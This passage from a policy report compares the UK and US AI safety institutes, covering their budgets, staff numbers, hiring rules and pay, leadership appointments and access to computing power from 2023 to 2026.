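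The Technology Modernization Fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, shows that NIST had received the entire $10 million and had obligated $6.23 million, meaning it had signed contracts or otherwise committed itself to pay that amount. The page also gives a "repayment status" of 20%. This most likely means that NIST has repaid a fifth of what it owes, which would match the first of five equal instalments and come to $1 million if NIST agreed to repay half of the $10 million. The 20% could also be a share of the original $10 million, in which case NIST has repaid $2 million.

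The $6.23 million is one of the few figures that show how the institute's money was used, rather than how it was allowed to be used. The page is undated, so it is hard to judge whether NIST was slow to commit the money. Still, NIST had called its funding inadequate, yet had left more than a third of its largest single payment uncommitted. A staff shortage could explain this, because someone has to design a project and write a contract before an agency can commit money to it. NIST may also have been spreading the money over several years because it did not expect any more.

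### The same limit in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, almost halfway through fiscal 2025, Congress passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the year instead of a normal appropriation. The law extended the 2024 arrangement until 30 September 2025, as Public Knowledge (2025) and 23 other organisations noted in a letter that May. NIST could again use up to $10 million of its laboratory budget for the institute, and that budget was again $857.2 million. Congress did not grant the request for $47.7 million.

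This time a continuing resolution helped preserve the institute, because the previous year's budget already included it. NIST could keep funding it even though the new administration had not decided what to do with it. But the spending limit stayed the same while the institute had more to do.

The May 2025 letter again requested $47.7 million, a 14-month-old figure from the previous president. No newer figure was available because NIST had not yet published its detailed request for fiscal 2026 and the Trump administration's outline did not mention the agency's AI work. The letter had far fewer signatories than the 2024 one, including far fewer large companies. Anthropic had joined, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2024, did not sign again. Some may not have been asked, so their absence is weak evidence that they had changed their minds.

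For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, or 28%, to $831.9 million. Ending support for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small and medium-sized manufacturers, accounted for $175 million of the cut. NIST's laboratories would have lost the other $150 million, about a sixth of their budget. MeriTalk reports that the administration justified the cut by claiming that NIST had funded educational awards to "advance a radical climate agenda". A House subcommittee rejected the proposal and voted to raise the budget by nearly $123 million.

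Congress agreed on a final version of the fiscal 2026 appropriations bill in January 2026, after a long government shutdown. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the explanatory statement, which provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to expand this work through the institute, by then called CAISI. This was the third year in a row that Congress set a maximum for the institute.

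The minimum was a gain for NIST's AI researchers. The appropriation also stopped agencies from cutting or reprogramming the programmes listed in the statement unless the appropriations committees agreed first. The $55 million is 57% more than the $35 million in the 2025 budget submission, but the two figures may cover different activities, so it is unclear whether the AI programme as a whole grew. The institute itself gained no such guarantee, although Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies described the $10 million as "allocated" to it in a letter to House appropriators that April.

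The rest of the 2026 budget is also easy to misread. NIST's total rose by 60%, from $1,156.9 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847.1 million in fiscal 2026, but funding for its laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, as Gates and Szakal confirm in their slides. Earmarks made up $663.2 million, or 96%, of the increase in NIST's total. Congress had included none in fiscal 2025, and in fiscal 2026 it included $405.3 million for outside research projects and $257.9 million for outside construction. The remaining 4% was an additional $40.2 million for NIST's facilities, less the $13.3 million that the laboratories lost.

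So the institute still depended on a shrinking laboratory budget. By fiscal 2026 that budget was 5% below its 2023 level in cash terms, and further below it after inflation. NIST planned to protect the administration's priorities, which included standards for "critical and emerging" technologies, and to spread the cut over its other work. AI would normally count as one of these technologies, so the institute was probably safer than most of NIST. But the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan when Gates and Szakal presented the slides in late March 2026, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

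### The arguments for more money and for restraint

Supporters' simplest argument for a larger budget was that the president had given NIST many new duties that Congress had not funded. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that Congress had cut NIST's budget while its members talked about competing with China. A Senate working group on AI had also set a goal of $32 billion a year for non-defence AI work, and the institute's $10 million was 0.03% of that.

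According to FedScoop, Stevens welcomed the TMF money but also argued that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, had asked for an additional $10 million for the institute, which Congress had not granted. An agency can use a one-time payment for a contract or equipment, but creating a permanent job with money that will run out is risky. Funding of "up to $10 million" that Congress has to renew each year is only slightly better.

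NIST also argued that its research pays for itself, citing in its budget submission a series of studies in which each dollar invested had created $47 of value in the economy. That figure is an average over research that NIST or others chose to study, most of it on established subjects such as measurement and calibration, so it can't be applied to a new institute that had hardly published anything. The coalitions argued more cautiously that good tests and standards would let the public trust AI, and that this would help American companies.

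Arguments for limiting the institute's funding were mostly about public spending in general. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 had limited what Congress could spend, and Szakal warned in June 2024 that this constrained the money available. House Republicans wanted to cut non-defence spending across the board in fiscal 2025, including, according to Axios, a 6% cut to NIST. The Trump administration's complaint about climate awards a year later was also unrelated to AI. None of these positions was based on an assessment of the institute, but a limit on total spending would still have affected it.

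A critic of the institute's $47.7 million request specifically could have cited NIST's own evidence that it was meeting its deadlines. More than half of the money would have gone to outside contractors and grant recipients, so Congress could have asked for a smaller request with the same 44 posts. It was also reasonable to want to see what the institute did with its first $10 million before giving it several times as much, though this argument weakened each year as Congress renewed the same limit without visibly basing it on results.

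A general shortage of money is also a poor explanation for the $10 million limit in fiscal 2026. That year Congress put 66 times that amount into earmarked projects in NIST's budget, and it could have doubled the limit by cutting the earmarks by 1.5%. Each earmark has a member of Congress to defend it and a town or university that will notice if it disappears. The institute had supporters in both parties, but no state or district would have lost much from keeping the limit at $10 million.

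### Fiscal 2027

The next appropriation was still unsettled in the summer of 2026. In slides from June, NIST (2026) presented a request to "resource" the institute to lead American testing of commercial AI systems. Its tasks would include cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, the analysis of leading Chinese models and the general state of progress in AI. The previous year's outline had not mentioned AI at NIST. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) shows that the committee was examining the request, including NIST's priorities, on 22 July, ten weeks before the fiscal year began. That committee can recommend and authorise spending, but the money has to come through the appropriations committees.

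Any new total for NIST will need to be checked for earmarks, as the last one was. AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics, leaves earmarks out of most of its figures because they have become so large. If Congress again relies on a continuing resolution, the institute would normally keep the $10 million limit it has had since 2024, and could begin its new tasks only with money that NIST moved from other work.

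## How many people worked at each institute?

The UK institute grew from one researcher in June 2023 to more than 100 technical staff in 2025/26. These figures come from the government and exclude policy and operations staff. The US institute had about a dozen staff in October 2024 and probably between 20 and 40 in mid-2026. The US figures are less certain because the first is an outside estimate and the second is inferred from the institute's budget and a comparison with the UK institute. In February 2025 reporters expected mass dismissals at NIST that would severely cut the US institute's staff, but in March NIST dismissed far fewer people than expected, none of them technical staff.

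### The UK institute's technical staff

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher when Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023. It later told Parliament in a written answer that it had 14, all in the Frontier AI Taskforce, and that it intended to hire more. The answer most likely dates from between 7 September 2023, when the Taskforce took that name, and early November, when it became the institute.

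By 5 February, the institute had "onboarded" 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024). "Onboarded" could mean everyone hired, including people who had since left. Hogarth announced two departures in the same report. David Krueger, who had helped to set up the Taskforce, was returning to academic work. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the institute had announced as a research director only in October, would collaborate with it in some other way. If the 23 included both of them, 21 remained. In May the AI Security Institute gave a clearer count, a current team of over 30.

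Hogarth's "core KPI" (key performance indicator) was the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI rather than its headcount. That total rose from 150 in November to 168 in January. If all those years belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged just over seven years each, which would make the team fairly senior. The measure also made slow hiring look better, because one experienced researcher could add as many years as several juniors.

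The UK AI Security Institute's team had more than tripled by 2025/26. In DSIT's annual report for that year, permanent secretary Emran Mian wrote that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. The institute gave the same figure on its website in November 2026.

| Date | Number | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | AI researchers in DSIT | AI Security Institute |
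| Probably September to November 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the Taskforce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers "onboarded" | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers on the team | AI Security Institute |
| 2025/26 | Over 100 | Technical staff | DSIT |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | UK AI Security Institute |

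Between February and May 2024 the institute gained at least eight researchers, a little over two a month. At that pace it would have ended the year with about 48, just short of Hogarth's target. It is unclear whether the institute reached it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from October 2024, mentions only "dozens of researchers", which fits either outcome. The institute added about 70 people between May 2024 and March 2026, or roughly three a month, so hiring had sped up somewhat.

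Some of that growth may come from the change of label from "technical researchers" to "technical staff", a broader term that could include software engineers who maintain the institute's testing systems. The effect is probably small, because the institute was already recruiting both research engineers and research scientists in May 2024, and Hogarth most likely counted both.

The institute may have still been growing in late 2026 even though the staff figure remained "over 100", since that phrase would be accurate for 101 people or for 180. The website also described the institute as "scaling quickly", but that text was meant to attract applicants, and the budget figure on the same website was probably out of date. The annual report is the better source for the number of staff, although it also gives only a minimum.

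### How many people did the UK institute have in total?

In February 2024 a minister gave Parliament a much larger number, but it covered the AI Safety Institute and the AI Policy Directorate together. Asked how many civil servants were working on the government's register of AI risks, Bhatti (2024), answering for DSIT in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that ten officials worked in the central AI risk function, which owns the register. He added that they were part of the "wider AI Policy Directorate and AI Safety Institute of roughly 200 officials".

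The 200 therefore covered the institute and a policy directorate together. Bhatti listed teams for AI regulation, strategy and risk, British AI capability and international engagement. Two weeks before his answer, Hogarth had counted 23 technical researchers, or 11.5% of the 200. The institute's share was larger because it also had policy and operations staff, but Bhatti did not say how much larger. Treating 200 as the institute's headcount would make it look several times bigger than its research team, and it would then seem to have shrunk to "over 100" two years later.

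In 2026, IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated the cost of a larger US institute. It assumed one member of support staff for every six to ten technical staff, and described this as in line with the UK institute and with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would have 10 to 17 support staff in leadership, operations and similar jobs, for a rough total of 110 to 117 people in 2026.

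The real total is probably higher, because IFP listed policy teams separately from support staff, and the UK institute also runs grant programmes, which need administrators. "Over 100" may also mean well over 100. But the estimate suggests that most of the institute's staff are researchers and engineers, so its technical headcount is a better guide to its overall size than an ordinary government department's would be.

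Hogarth and Mian did not say whether they were counting people or full-time equivalents. This could have affected the count noticeably in early 2024, when two of the institute's three research directors, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, were university academics who may have worked there part-time. A few part-time staff would matter much less in a total of more than 100.

### The US institute in 2024

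The US institute's leaders are easier to count than its staff. In 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed five people to join Elizabeth Kelly, the director, and Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, on the leadership team, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, became head of AI safety. Adam Russell became chief vision officer, Mara Campbell acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, Rob Reich senior adviser, and Mark Latonero head of international engagement. Of the seven, only Christiano and Tabassi had clearly technical titles.

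In October 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* put the US institute's staff at "around a dozen". If all seven leaders were still there, that left only about five other employees. The institute may have had so few after less than a year because NIST was short of money and had appointed the managers early. The count may also have excluded people who did the institute's work but were not its employees.

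Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reports about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs at NIST. That is 800 more than NIST's count of "associates", probably because the two figures include different groups. After the institute was renamed CAISI, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to join as federal employees or guest researchers, or through non-profit organisations. A count of employees would leave out the guest researchers and those who joined through non-profits.

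NIST's budget documents don't show how many people worked at the US institute either. Its March 2024 submission included 28 AI posts, but some were held by people who had worked at NIST before the institute existed and may never have joined it.

We can check the figure of a dozen against the institute's funding. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, which is 1.8 times a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. It adds 10% for other overheads, then increases that total by 18% (10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing). This brings the budget needed per employee to about $454,000 ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18).

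Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, enough for 22 people at that rate. But *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that NIST may have committed closer to $6 million. That would have paid for 13 people. The close match with "around a dozen" is partly luck, because the institute was hiring during the year and did not pay everyone for all twelve months. Still, it makes the outside estimate believable, and it is unlikely that the paper missed 40 or 50 employees.

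On these figures, the UK institute had at least two and a half times as many technical researchers in May 2024 as the US institute had total staff in October 2024.

### The dismissals of early 2025

Reports in February 2025 suggested that the US institute was about to lose most of its staff. According to Axios' *Scoop*, published on 19 February, NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15% of its employees. They included 74 postdocs and more than half of the staff running semiconductor programmes under the CHIPS and Science Act. Axios wrote that the institute "is gutted", although the dismissals had not yet happened.

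The other main report that day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), gave a similar number, up to about 500, and reported that some employees had been told in person that they would lose their jobs. But some of its sources said nobody had made a final decision on the number, and it said only that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". Both outlets relied on anonymous sources.

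Fears for the institute were reasonable because the Trump administration was dismissing probationary employees, who have fewer protections than permanent staff. Federal probation usually lasts one or two years, and Bloomberg Government noted that it can also apply to recently promoted staff. The institute was little more than a year old, and according to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, most of its staff were still on probation, so the cuts "may prove fatal". Dismissing every probationary employee could have nearly emptied the institute, while barely affecting an older NIST laboratory full of long-serving scientists.

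In March, Axios reported that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees that week, about 15% of the expected 497. Of those dismissed, 42 worked in the semiconductor offices and 31 elsewhere at NIST, and none were technical staff. Axios did not report how many of the 31 worked for the institute, so 31 is the most it can have lost in this round. The real number must have been much lower if the institute still had only about a dozen staff, since Christiano and the other researchers were not cut, and it may have been zero.

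It is unclear why the number fell so far. The administration may have narrowed its plans after the outcry in February, or the 497 may have been everyone NIST could easily dismiss. Several of the advocates who spoke to Meyer condemned the cuts only on the condition that the reports were true, so their alarm is not evidence that the dismissals took place.

The figure of 73 also covers only one week's dismissals, so it excludes people who resigned or accepted a buyout. The clearest example is Kelly, who had announced in early February that she was leaving. Laurie Locascio had also left her post as NIST's director at the start of the year to run a private standards organisation, so neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head when the mass dismissals were reported. It is uncertain how many of the institute's other staff left voluntarily that spring, but for a team of about a dozen, even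 three or four resignations would have been a serious loss.

### The US institute since its renaming

The institute kept at least some of its technical leadership. Christiano was still head of AI safety more than a year after the reports of the institute's destruction, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer described the institute as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

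Transformer also wrote that the UK institute had "more than three times" the staff of the US one, but did not give the numbers behind the ratio. If the UK institute had 110 to 117 people, the US one had fewer than 37 to 39. If the UK institute had 150, the US one could have had almost 50. The comparison is less useful if Transformer compared the UK's technical staff with everyone at the US institute.

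IFP's cost figures suggest a similar size. IFP put the US institute's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, including that year's $5 million share of its money from the Technology Modernization Fund. At IFP's assumed cost of $454,000 a person, this would pay for 33 people, or 22 without the fund's money. The number could be higher if NIST paid some of the institute's staff from other budgets or if salaries were lower than IFP assumed. A range of 20 to 40 is therefore a reasonable estimate for mid-2026, but it is not a headcount.

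If this estimate is right, the US institute was larger in 2026 than in October 2024, despite the cuts at NIST. The sources had some reason to stress how small it was, because IFP was arguing for a budget of $84 million and Transformer that the institute lacked money and influence. But the budget figures behind the estimate match what Congress and the Technology Modernization Fund provided. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* lists 100 full-time equivalents for the US institute in its appendix, but those are posts it recommended that Congress fund.

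NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the initials of the institute's latest name, lists six teams at the institute and describes them as small. They cover the security of AI agents, AI in practical use, chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, assessment of frontier models, and partnerships. If the institute had 33 staff and none worked solely in management, each team would have five or six people. On 30 September 2026 none of the six teams was hiring, although one still took part in a research associateship scheme run through the National Academies.

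Hiring was closed, so any departure would shrink the institute. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the institute's director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he took the job. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, according to CyberScoop. By November the director of NIST was also acting as the institute's director. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) called the institute "tiny" and reported that it had "experienced departures", but did not give a number.

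The Trump administration was also planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed an October 2026 report by The Information. A month later, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which the administration had asked officials to report informally to a White House office. Three people would be about a tenth of a staff of 33. If they remain on NIST's payroll, they will still count toward the institute's headcount, even if the White House directs their work.

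## How did each institute hire technical experts?

AI companies could pay far more than either institute, so both governments had to make exceptions to their usual rules and offer researchers something besides money. The UK institute added an allowance of more than 60% to civil service salaries, accepted technical staff of almost any nationality and used a few respected researchers to attract others. The US institute could skip some standard hiring steps, but the law capped its salaries and it advertised its technical posts only to US citizens.

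### Civil service pay with an allowance on top

The UK institute pays its technical staff a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page describes the allowance as part of normal pay, which staff can spend as they like. In June 2026 the institute's *Research Engineer* advert put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on experience and the scope of the job. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to each employee's pension. The last column of the table applies that rate to the advertised salaries.

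| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

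At level 7, the allowance makes up almost half of the salary. The institute pays no pension contributions on the allowance, which saves it about £20,000 a year for each person at that level. Its contribution on the rest of the salary is still generous, since the legal minimum for British employers is 3% of a band of earnings.

The civil service already had a pay framework for digital, data and technology (DDaT) specialists. The institute placed the research engineer post outside it, on the grounds that the work required deep expertise in frontier AI safety. It could therefore pay research engineers more without raising salaries across the department.

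New recruits at level 5 started on the same cash salary in June 2026 as in April 2024, though individual staff may have moved up a level in that time. In April 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised a post at levels 5 and 6 for £105,000 to £135,000, with a base of £54,710. By June 2026 the level 5 base had risen to £61,620, but total pay still started at £105,000 because the institute had cut the allowance on top of it by the same amount. Only the pension contribution rose, from about £14,800 to £17,900.

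These salaries were more competitive with universities and public research institutes than with AI companies. In 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered senior research associates at most £58,482, less than UK AISI's lowest technical salary. UK AISI could pay its most senior researchers more than the table shows. When it advertised for a research director in 2025, it gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual range for senior technical staff but said it would consider more for this role.

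### Secondments, visas and San Francisco

The AI Safety Institute's early contracts were short. In April 2024 it advertised a 12 to 24 month role, open as a temporary post, a loan from another part of government or a secondment. The advert listed the temporary option as "not fair and open", meaning it fell outside the full competition normally required for a permanent civil service job. A May 2024 advert had the same terms and also allowed part-time work.

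Such contracts suit a professor on leave, who has a job to return to. They are less attractive to someone who has to give up a permanent company job, particularly as DSIT had promised the institute funding for the rest of the decade. The UK institute also made an agreement with the US institute in April 2024 that covered transfers of expert staff, and announced secondment routes with Canada the following month.

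The UK institute had a bigger advantage in its nationality rules. It can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the usual civil service rules. But some posts require security vetting. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. The June 2026 advert included a "strong preference" for people eligible for a counter-terrorism check. A researcher new to the UK could therefore get a visa and a job but might have to wait before working on the most sensitive tests.

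Applicants for technical roles submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews before any vetting. The careers page doesn't give a total time for this process. Geoffrey Irving, the best-documented hire, left Google DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024, but that gap doesn't show how long hiring took because he spent it travelling with his family and working on mathematics.

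In May 2024 the AI Security Institute announced an office in San Francisco, where it hoped to recruit more researchers and work closely with the US institute. This was sensible, because the main obstacle for many candidates was having to move their families to London. But the office probably did not become important for hiring. The careers page now lists London and six other British cities as places to work and does not mention San Francisco. The 2025 notice for a research director required at least three days a week in London.

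### Why did senior researchers join?

Hogarth used strong early hires to attract others. In his February 2024 progress report, he recalled a potential recruit who had doubted in July 2023 that the Taskforce would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". In the same report, he announced Irving as a research director and invited readers to apply if they wanted to work with Irving and three colleagues.

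The four came from AI companies and universities. Irving had led teams on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer in May 2024. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, came to lead work on AI's effects on society. He had also collaborated with DeepMind since its early days as a start-up. Yarin Gal was an associate professor who worked on machine learning.

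In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons for his move. He thought that safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI itself, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices. He also expected to achieve more at the institute than in a company's safety team, because very few senior researchers were doing technical work connected with policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one preferred the institute.

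Commercial pressure was part of his reasoning. He told TIME in September 2024 that even companies that wanted to put safety first were "not in a position where that's easy to do". While working at a company, he had also worried that his safety research was speeding up AI in general. He thought the arguments for doing such work were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day", so the new job came as a relief.

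He also had a good deal of freedom. When he asked what he would do if others were already covering the tests, someone at the institute asked for his ideas, and he filled a whiteboard with them. In his first days he helped word the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit. The institute now advertises this combination of research and influence to all applicants, along with early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and no pressure to make products.

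Irving's account, published on the institute's website, was also a recruitment text and ended with an appeal for applicants. Researchers who turned the institute down for a higher salary have not published comparable essays, so it is impossible to tell how many people with his skills found the same reasons persuasive. But he repeated them in 2026 in *Reflections on AISI*, when he was leaving and had less need to be polite, and called the job his favourite to date. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and planned to start a non-profit there. The institute might have kept him if it had had a working San Francisco office.

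In May 2024, Research Professional News reported that the House of Commons science committee had praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and asked the next government to keep empowering it to recruit. The careers page now lists Irving and Gal, both members of the founding group, as former staff.

### The federal pay ceiling

Most US federal office workers are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades with ten steps in each, plus a supplement that depends on local wages. By law, the total cannot exceed the salary of one rank of senior political appointee. NIST has its own system, with broader bands and pay linked to performance, but the salaries it advertises for AI specialists have the same upper limit.

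NIST's *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) advertised a technical post at the US institute with a salary of $103,490 to $191,900. The person hired would test models and their safeguards, attack them to find flaws, and build software for this work. The maximum salary rises slightly in most years. It was $195,200 in NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025), from January 2025, and in its *Apply on USAJobs*, a listing for a research scientist from December 2025.

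The two institutes offered similar salaries. In May 2024, the UK institute's range was £85,000 to £135,000, or roughly $108,000 to $171,000 at about $1.27 to the pound. The US institute could pay its best candidates about $20,000 more than the top of that range. But American technology companies pay more than most British employers, so the same salary was probably less competitive in Washington or San Francisco than in London.

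AI companies have no such ceiling, and they can offer shares as well as a salary. The White House's AI and Tech Talent Task Force conceded in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) that the government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles. According to Frazier's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025), Lynne Parker, who had worked on AI policy in the first Trump administration, also warned that much higher wages were drawing experts into private labs.

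NIST did not plan to pay most recruits the maximum salary, even if Congress gave it more money. Its 2025 budget request set aside $163,796 a year for each of the most senior new computer scientists and $99,097 for each of the most junior, with an average of about $136,500 across the 14 posts. A higher pay ceiling would have helped with a few exceptional candidates, but for the rest, NIST's budget limited pay more than the ceiling did.

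### Faster hiring and temporary posts

The federal government could do more to speed up hiring than to raise pay. Agencies normally have to rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans, but direct-hire authority lets them appoint any qualified person without these steps. Fortune (2024) reported that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, had just extended this authority to four kinds of AI job across the government. By April 2024, the task force listed six kinds.

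The US institute used direct hire for jobs in policy as well as research. NIST's *Supervisory Management and Program Analyst* advertised a post in San Francisco that involved relations with companies and other agencies. NIST justified direct hire by citing a "severe shortage of candidates", a phrase CAISI repeated in a 2026 advert. Managers elsewhere in government were slower to use direct hire, and only about 30% of AI-related job adverts used it in the first months after President Biden's executive order.

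NIST's hiring process still had some odd features. The November 2024 advert was open for only one week. NIST classified the job as "IT Specialist", so applicants had to show experience in customer service and attention to detail as well as in testing AI models. A doctorate could not replace the required year of specialised experience. In the December 2025 competition, NIST would read only the first two pages of a CV, a difficulty for scientists with long publication lists. By 2026 the US institute was advertising for a "Member of Technical Staff", a title common at AI companies.

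Direct hire could do little to protect recruitment from politics. NIST opened applications for the supervisor's post on 16 January 2025 and closed them on 22 January. In between, President Trump took office and froze federal hiring. Reports of mass dismissals at NIST followed within weeks. Frazier warned that experts who had considered working for the government might reconsider because the jobs looked insecure. Job security had been one of the few advantages of federal employment for people giving up a company salary.

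Temporary postings were one way around the pay scale. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or eligible non-profit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four. The person can stay on the home organisation's payroll while the agency repays some or all of the cost. Agencies could also make their own temporary appointments of up to four years to carry out the executive order. NIST has not published how many people joined the institute by each route.

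The US institute was one of many bodies recruiting in what the Biden administration called its National AI Talent Surge. In the month after the executive order, applications for AI jobs through the government's technology fellowships and similar programmes rose by an average of 288%. Agencies and programmes had hired more than 172 people by the end of March 2024, and the White House reported 250 by October. Agencies planned over 500 more hires by September 2025 and said they would need another 350 beyond those.

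These totals include lawyers, programme managers and recruiters, and most of the jobs involved using AI in government. The number who could test a frontier model must have been much smaller. The US institute also had to compete with richer departments. Homeland Security was using direct hire to recruit 50 technologists for its AI Corps, about four times the institute's staff in October 2024.

### The US leadership and the objections to Christiano

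Raimondo chose leaders from more varied backgrounds than the British did. Of the five people she added in April 2024, only Paul Christiano came from AI safety research. According to FedScoop, he had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Adam Russell directed the AI division of an institute at the University of Southern California, and Mara Campbell came from another Commerce Department agency. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Rob Reich was a Stanford professor of political science and Mark Latonero was deputy director of the White House office for the national AI initiative.

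In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the most urgent risks. On a podcast the year before, Christiano had put the chance of AI ending in "doom" at about 50/50. Staff reportedly also objected that Raimondo had chosen him directly and that NIST had rushed him through the hiring process.

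Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for work the executive order had given NIST, such as assessing whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. He added on social media that a quick appointment deserved praise because the order's deadlines required speed. But he understood why NIST's scientists were nervous about testing for "hypothetical risks", and he thought Raimondo should reconsider if the appointment would drive out the agency's best people.

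VentureBeat's report of a staff revolt at NIST is weak evidence that one occurred. It cited at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" but did not say they worked at NIST. It did not name anyone who had threatened to leave or say how many had. It also repeated a description of effective altruists as "cult-like" without naming anyone who had used it. Raimondo went ahead with the appointments, calling the new leaders "the best in their fields", and Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, publicly welcomed them.

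NIST had already faced complaints about procedure in December 2023, when members of the House science committee from both parties criticised it for a lack of transparency over planned research grants connected with the institute. VentureBeat linked their letter to a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with its own ties to effective altruism. NIST's reputation rests on slow, open and methodical work, so a hurried appointment could worry its scientists even if they had no objection to Christiano's views.

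### Did the institutes recruit from too small a circle?

Companies and a few safety organisations had trained most people who knew how to test frontier models. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, and had started a project, which later became METR, to test companies' models. Few career civil servants or measurement scientists had comparable experience in 2023. If the institutes had refused to hire from the companies and safety organisations, they would have had to spend years training their own testers or rely on the companies' results.

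Recruits from AI companies risk bringing their former colleagues' assumptions with them, as Irving came to think he had. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside AI companies, because they had the models and the computing power. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He thinks the companies' safety teams work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent organisations might find methods the companies have missed.

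His change of mind supports both sides of the argument. He did bring a narrow outlook from his company, but he lost it only after he left for a government job. It would be risky to expect the same of every expert, especially those on short contracts who then return to their old employer or a similar one.

The UK institute was more exposed to this problem than the American one. Irving and Leung came from the companies whose models the institute would test. Rumman Chowdhury, whose non-profit Humane Intelligence organises public tests of AI systems, might have balanced their influence, but she left early on. Summerfield's team broadened the work by studying social effects. In the United States, the narrowness that critics feared applied to one of seven leaders, but he was in charge of AI safety.

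Checks on financial interests solve only part of the problem. The US institute's November 2024 job advert required new staff to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that. The disclosure can show whether employees own shares in a company whose model they are testing, but not whether they tend to worry more about catastrophic risks than about bias or fraud, or the reverse. The shortage of skills is a good reason to let former company researchers build and run the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them alone decide which dangers to test for.

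## What computing power could each institute use?

In November 2023 the British government promised the UK institute priority access to its new public AI supercomputers, and by August 2025 the institute's researchers had published work that used one of them. The US institute had a non-binding offer of time on the Department of Energy's (DOE) supercomputers, but no known public record shows that it used them. The difference mattered more for research that changes a model or examines its internal workings than for testing companies' models, which run on the companies' own chips.

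### What does testing need computers for?

In the simplest tests, staff send questions to a company's model through its API, the interface that customers' software also uses. The model runs in the company's data centre, so the tester needs an ordinary computer and enough money for the bill, which depends on the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the model reads and writes.

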